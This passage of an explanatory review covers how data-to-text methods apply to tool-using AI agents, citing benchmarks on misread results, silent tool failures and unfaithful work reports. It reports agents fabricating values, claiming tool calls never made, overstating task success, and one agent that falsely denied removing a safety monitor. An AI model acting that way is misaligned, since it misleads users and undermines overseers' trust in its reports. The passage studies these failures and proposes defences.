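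*VeriFin* (2026) is stricter. It calculates the figures independently from the source and compares them with the model's answer. In tests with six models, it accepted no wrong answer among those whose correctness was known. This is close to the guarantee that insertion provides. The method also covers calculations, but it applies only to numerical claims.

Some automatic checks give too much weight to matching numbers. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a text reported a decrease as an increase. FActScore, a widely used measure of factual support, still gave the text a perfect score because the numbers in it appeared in the source.

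Free writing is slightly more fluent, because the model can fit the words to the value. Inserted values need rules for grammar and format. A template that says "{{ n }} players" prints "1 players" when n is 1, and inserting the Philippine growth rate exactly as stored would print fourteen decimal places. Other languages need more rules. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a program in which a model writes placeholders and code replaces them with patients' details. In German, the code has to change the name "Fehling" to "Fehlings" in the genitive, and "Herr" to "Herrn" where the grammar requires it.

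## Agents that report the results of their tools

When a program inserts the values, the text is sure to match what the source returned. But an agent is a language model that also decides which programs to call, reads their results and tells the user what it found or did. It may therefore copy a number correctly and use it to answer the wrong question, or report a step it never took.

### Analysis outside the model

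In *LLMs and Data-to-text* (2023), Reiter assessed how well language models perform each stage of the classical pipeline. He thought they were very good at wording and grammar, weaker at document planning, and poor at signal analysis and data interpretation. He thought their planning might improve, but that using them for analysis at all was a mistake. Everyone he had recently discussed this with recommended doing the analysis in separate software and giving the model the findings.

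Agents that write code partly follow this advice. In the system described in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), a model writes Python code to summarise a data set, and an ordinary computer process runs it. If the code crashes, another model revises it. The code does the arithmetic and finds the trends, and the model then chooses and words the findings, basing all later statistical statements on the program's output. But SumTime-Mousam's builders wrote their analysis code once and tested it against human forecasts, whereas an agent writes new code for each question, often without anyone reading it.

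Reiter's view of analysis still holds fairly well for models without tools, at least on large data sets. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026), in *CME-SpectrumBench*, asked recent models 190 questions about simulated physics measurements, each a grid of about 10,000 numbers with added noise and blur. A typical question was where a curve hidden in the grid had its lowest point. The score for an answer x, when the true value is x₀ and the typical experimental error is γ, was

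score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²)

An exact answer scores 1, and an answer that is off by the typical error scores 0.5. These are the best average scores:

| | All questions | Least noise or blur |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the numbers as text | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Model that could run Python | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Code written by a graduate student in three days | 0.45 | 0.61 |

When they could use Python, the best models did about as well as the student. Tools helped little when the noise was severe. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. A small sales table is also far easier to read than a grid of 10,000 numbers.

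It can also help a model to see the data itself, because a model that sees only its code's output can't notice anything the code didn't check. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave two open-weight models multiple-choice questions about series of numbers. Accuracy was 59% when the models saw only the numbers, 63% when they could only query the numbers with code, and 69% with both. Code was better for measuring volatility, but models that saw the numbers were better at spotting outliers (74% against 65%).

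Many researchers still keep tables out of the prompt. *SleuthBench* (2026) gives six frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, a Python tool instead of the table, because models without tools are unreliable even at finding a cell. The studies it cites as evidence are from 2024, so the precaution may matter less now.

### One question, four wrong answers

Suppose a company's sales table looks like this, in thousands of pounds:

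| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| February | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| March | 45 | 95 | 140 |

The database stores the six regional figures as six rows and calculates totals on request. A manager asks an agent how sales in March compared with February. The right answer is that they rose by £20,000, or about 17%. Here are four ways to get it wrong:

| Error | Call | Returned value | Sentence written |
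|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | Sales by month, North only | February 50, March 45 | Sales fell from £50,000 to £45,000. |
| Result misread | March total minus February total | 20 | Sales rose by 20%. |
| Cut-off result ignored | All rows | The first five rows, without South's 95 for March | Sales fell from £120,000 to £45,000. |
| No call | None | Nothing | I checked the table, and sales rose from £118,000 to £131,000. |

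Having a program insert the numbers would have prevented only the last error, because no tool returned 118 or 131. The other three sentences use returned values, or sums of them, without any copying mistake.

One sentence can make several claims that need separate checks. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent called the email program, that the program returned three messages, and that the messages are about the deadline.

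### Wrong queries and misread results

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested the effect of a wrong query by changing one argument in an agent's first call before it ran, for example replacing London with Manchester. Code then checked the agent's calls and the values in its answer separately. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52% to 75%. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26% to 71%. The agents could have noticed that a result was for the wrong city, for example, and repeated the call, but they rarely did.

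Three LLM judges scored the same runs, and their majority verdicts showed a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. The judges had descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of the correct answers, so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. The agents used models that are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. But a judge that saw neither the log nor the correct answer would have the same difficulty with a newer agent.

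The agents that Rechtorík and colleagues studied misread results more often than they made coding mistakes. In answers from agents working with code alone, an LLM judge found misinterpreted results in 33%, coding mistakes that affected the result in only 4%, and almost no invented numbers. The 33% is only approximate, since two human annotators agreed only moderately when they labelled a sample of the answers. In one case, the agent had to say how the period of a square wave changed. Its code listed the points where the series changed sign, the last of them about halfway through. The agent concluded that the wave ended there and overlooked a different pattern in the second half.

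Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, set a different trap. In 750 tasks, the tool returned a value that differed from the one a model might remember, such as an unexpected share price. Code and two LLM judges then put each response in one of four groups. These are the percentages for five of the 19 models:

| | Used the tool correctly | Made no call | Didn't use the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
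| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

When the four newer models did call the tool, they ignored the result or added to it only about 1–8% of the time. In most of their failures, they didn't call the tool at all. Soni's category for these missing calls includes both answers that falsely claim a lookup and answers from memory that don't claim one. Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls, but in several cases they wrote "Per" followed by a tool's name and plausible values.

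### Failed calls that look successful

A tool can fail but still return a success message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that only a tool could answer, such as a particular account's balance, and made every tool call fail. They classed a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as claiming it could not access account balances.

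| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0% |
| A response that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable text, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

The overall rate was 14.1%. The model never misled the user when the tool reported an error, but often did when it had to detect the failure itself.

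The two highest figures probably overstate the harm. "The current balance is #Zx!!" counts as a fabrication, but it would puzzle a customer more than mislead them, unlike an invented balance of $4,182.30. The low figure for cut-off responses may understate the risk, because the value in this test was visibly missing, whereas the cut-off sales table still contains a plausible figure for March.

Sethi and colleagues then required the model to begin each response with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the prompt instead told the model to verify the tool's result rather than rely on it, the rate fell only to 4.5%. The researchers think the status line works better because it gives the model an allowed alternative to answering, as "not mentioned" does in a clinical form. However, every tool call in the test failed, so the result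 doesn't show how often the line would lead a model to reject good data.

They also suggest turning silent failures into explicit errors before the result reaches the model. Ordinary code can do much of this by rejecting an empty result, a balance that isn't a number, or five rows from a table that has six. Similar checks would have stopped the false earthquake story.

An investigator also needs to know at which step the South row disappeared. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) recommends comparing the tool's output with what the connecting software passed on, and then with the agent's answer.

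Giving the agent access to the full output doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that operated a chemistry simulator whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the report cut to a fixed length, and others received a table of contents and could read any part. Both groups calculated the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often.

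### Results without a tool call

Gurram also counted runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without having called any tool. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model.

Much of this came from the software around the models. Commercial models ran no tool in 469 of the runs with an altered argument, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The software prioritized the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. Like many of BT-Nurse's errors, this was partly a fault in ordinary code. Programmers could fix it by stopping the model's output as soon as it requests a tool.

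Training can also make models more likely to invent tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote questions for 296 tools and withheld the tool each question needed. The model had either no tool or only an irrelevant one, so it should have said that it couldn't answer. They compared Qwen2.5 7B before and after two kinds of training that rewarded successful tool use:

| | Invented a tool when it had none | Invented or misused a tool when it had an irrelevant one | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
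|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training the model to reason about mathematics problems without tools also increased the rate. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is the factor most closely associated with the increase. That is plausible, but the model trained to reason also became much better at ordinary tool tasks, so a stronger habit of using tools could explain part of the difference.

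The effect was much smaller in a newer model, Qwen3 32B. With no tool available, it invented one for 5.1% of the 296 questions with reasoning switched off and 8.8% with it switched on. All the models in the study are small by current standards, so the effect in today's leading models is uncertain.

Telling the reasoning-trained Qwen2.5 model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped. Further training that favoured honest answers lowered its rate of using such tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

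### Reports written from the log

Agents report their actions as well as the values they find. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Of another 339 claims, which agents had withdrawn or corrected after users objected, 69% overstated the task's success. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied removing a safety monitor.

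LLM judges can have trouble detecting an agent's false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether they could identify failed customer-service tasks that the agent had reported as complete. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, partly because the judges relied on confident closing language. A simple program based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

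The builders of a data-to-text system would treat the log as the source and have rules write the account of what the agent did. For the cut-off sales result, a template could print:

| Required line | Text filled in by code |
|---|---|
| Queries run | 1, on the sales table, both regions, all months |
| Rows received | 5 of 6, output cut off |
| Failed calls | None |
| Planned steps not carried out | Comparison with the company accounts |

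The model could still write the sentence about March, but the manager would see the warning beside it. The template should print every line, even when the entry is "none", so that readers can't mistake a missing failure report for success. It would also print "Queries run: none" beside the invented figures and "North only" beside the wrong query. Another line, giving the returned value with its unit, "20 thousand pounds", would contradict the 20% rise.

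The evidence for this design is indirect. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that reporting evidence in a structured way was associated with far fewer unsupported claims after a failure, and Sethi and colleagues' single status line had a similar effect. But the model wrote that status line itself. If a program copied the status from the log instead, the model couldn't fill it in wrongly, provided the agent couldn't edit the log and the code had no bugs.

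### Steps that were missing or unsuitable

A log records only the steps that an agent took. To report skipped steps, a program also needs a list of what the agent should have done, just as a checker needs a list of important facts to find omissions in a clinical note. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a rule of this kind for agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The rule flags a run if the agent finished without cross-checking its answer. A single suitable call satisfies the rule, so passing it doesn't show that the check was good enough.

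A log also doesn't show whether an action achieved its purpose. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that this "ensures tables exist". A report generated from the log would have correctly stated that the agent added the code. But the code discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. Requiring the report to include whether the agent had run the program after the edit would have helped the user decide how far to trust the fix. Even a successful test may cover the wrong version or too few conditions.

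Judging such claims requires some understanding of the task. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that uses a list of common errors to compare each claim in a report with the log. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%, about 13 points higher than when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. The detector only checks whether the log supports what the agent wrote, so it does not catch an agent that chose the wrong work. If an agent accurately reports that sales in the North fell, it passes this check even though the manager asked about the whole company.

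Long logs make content selection a problem again. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and many of its failed calls will be harmless first attempts. Listing them all could make the important one hard to find, but a rule that drops minor failures could repeat BT-45's mistake with the faulty sensor. A cautious rule would leave out a failed call only if the same call later succeeded.
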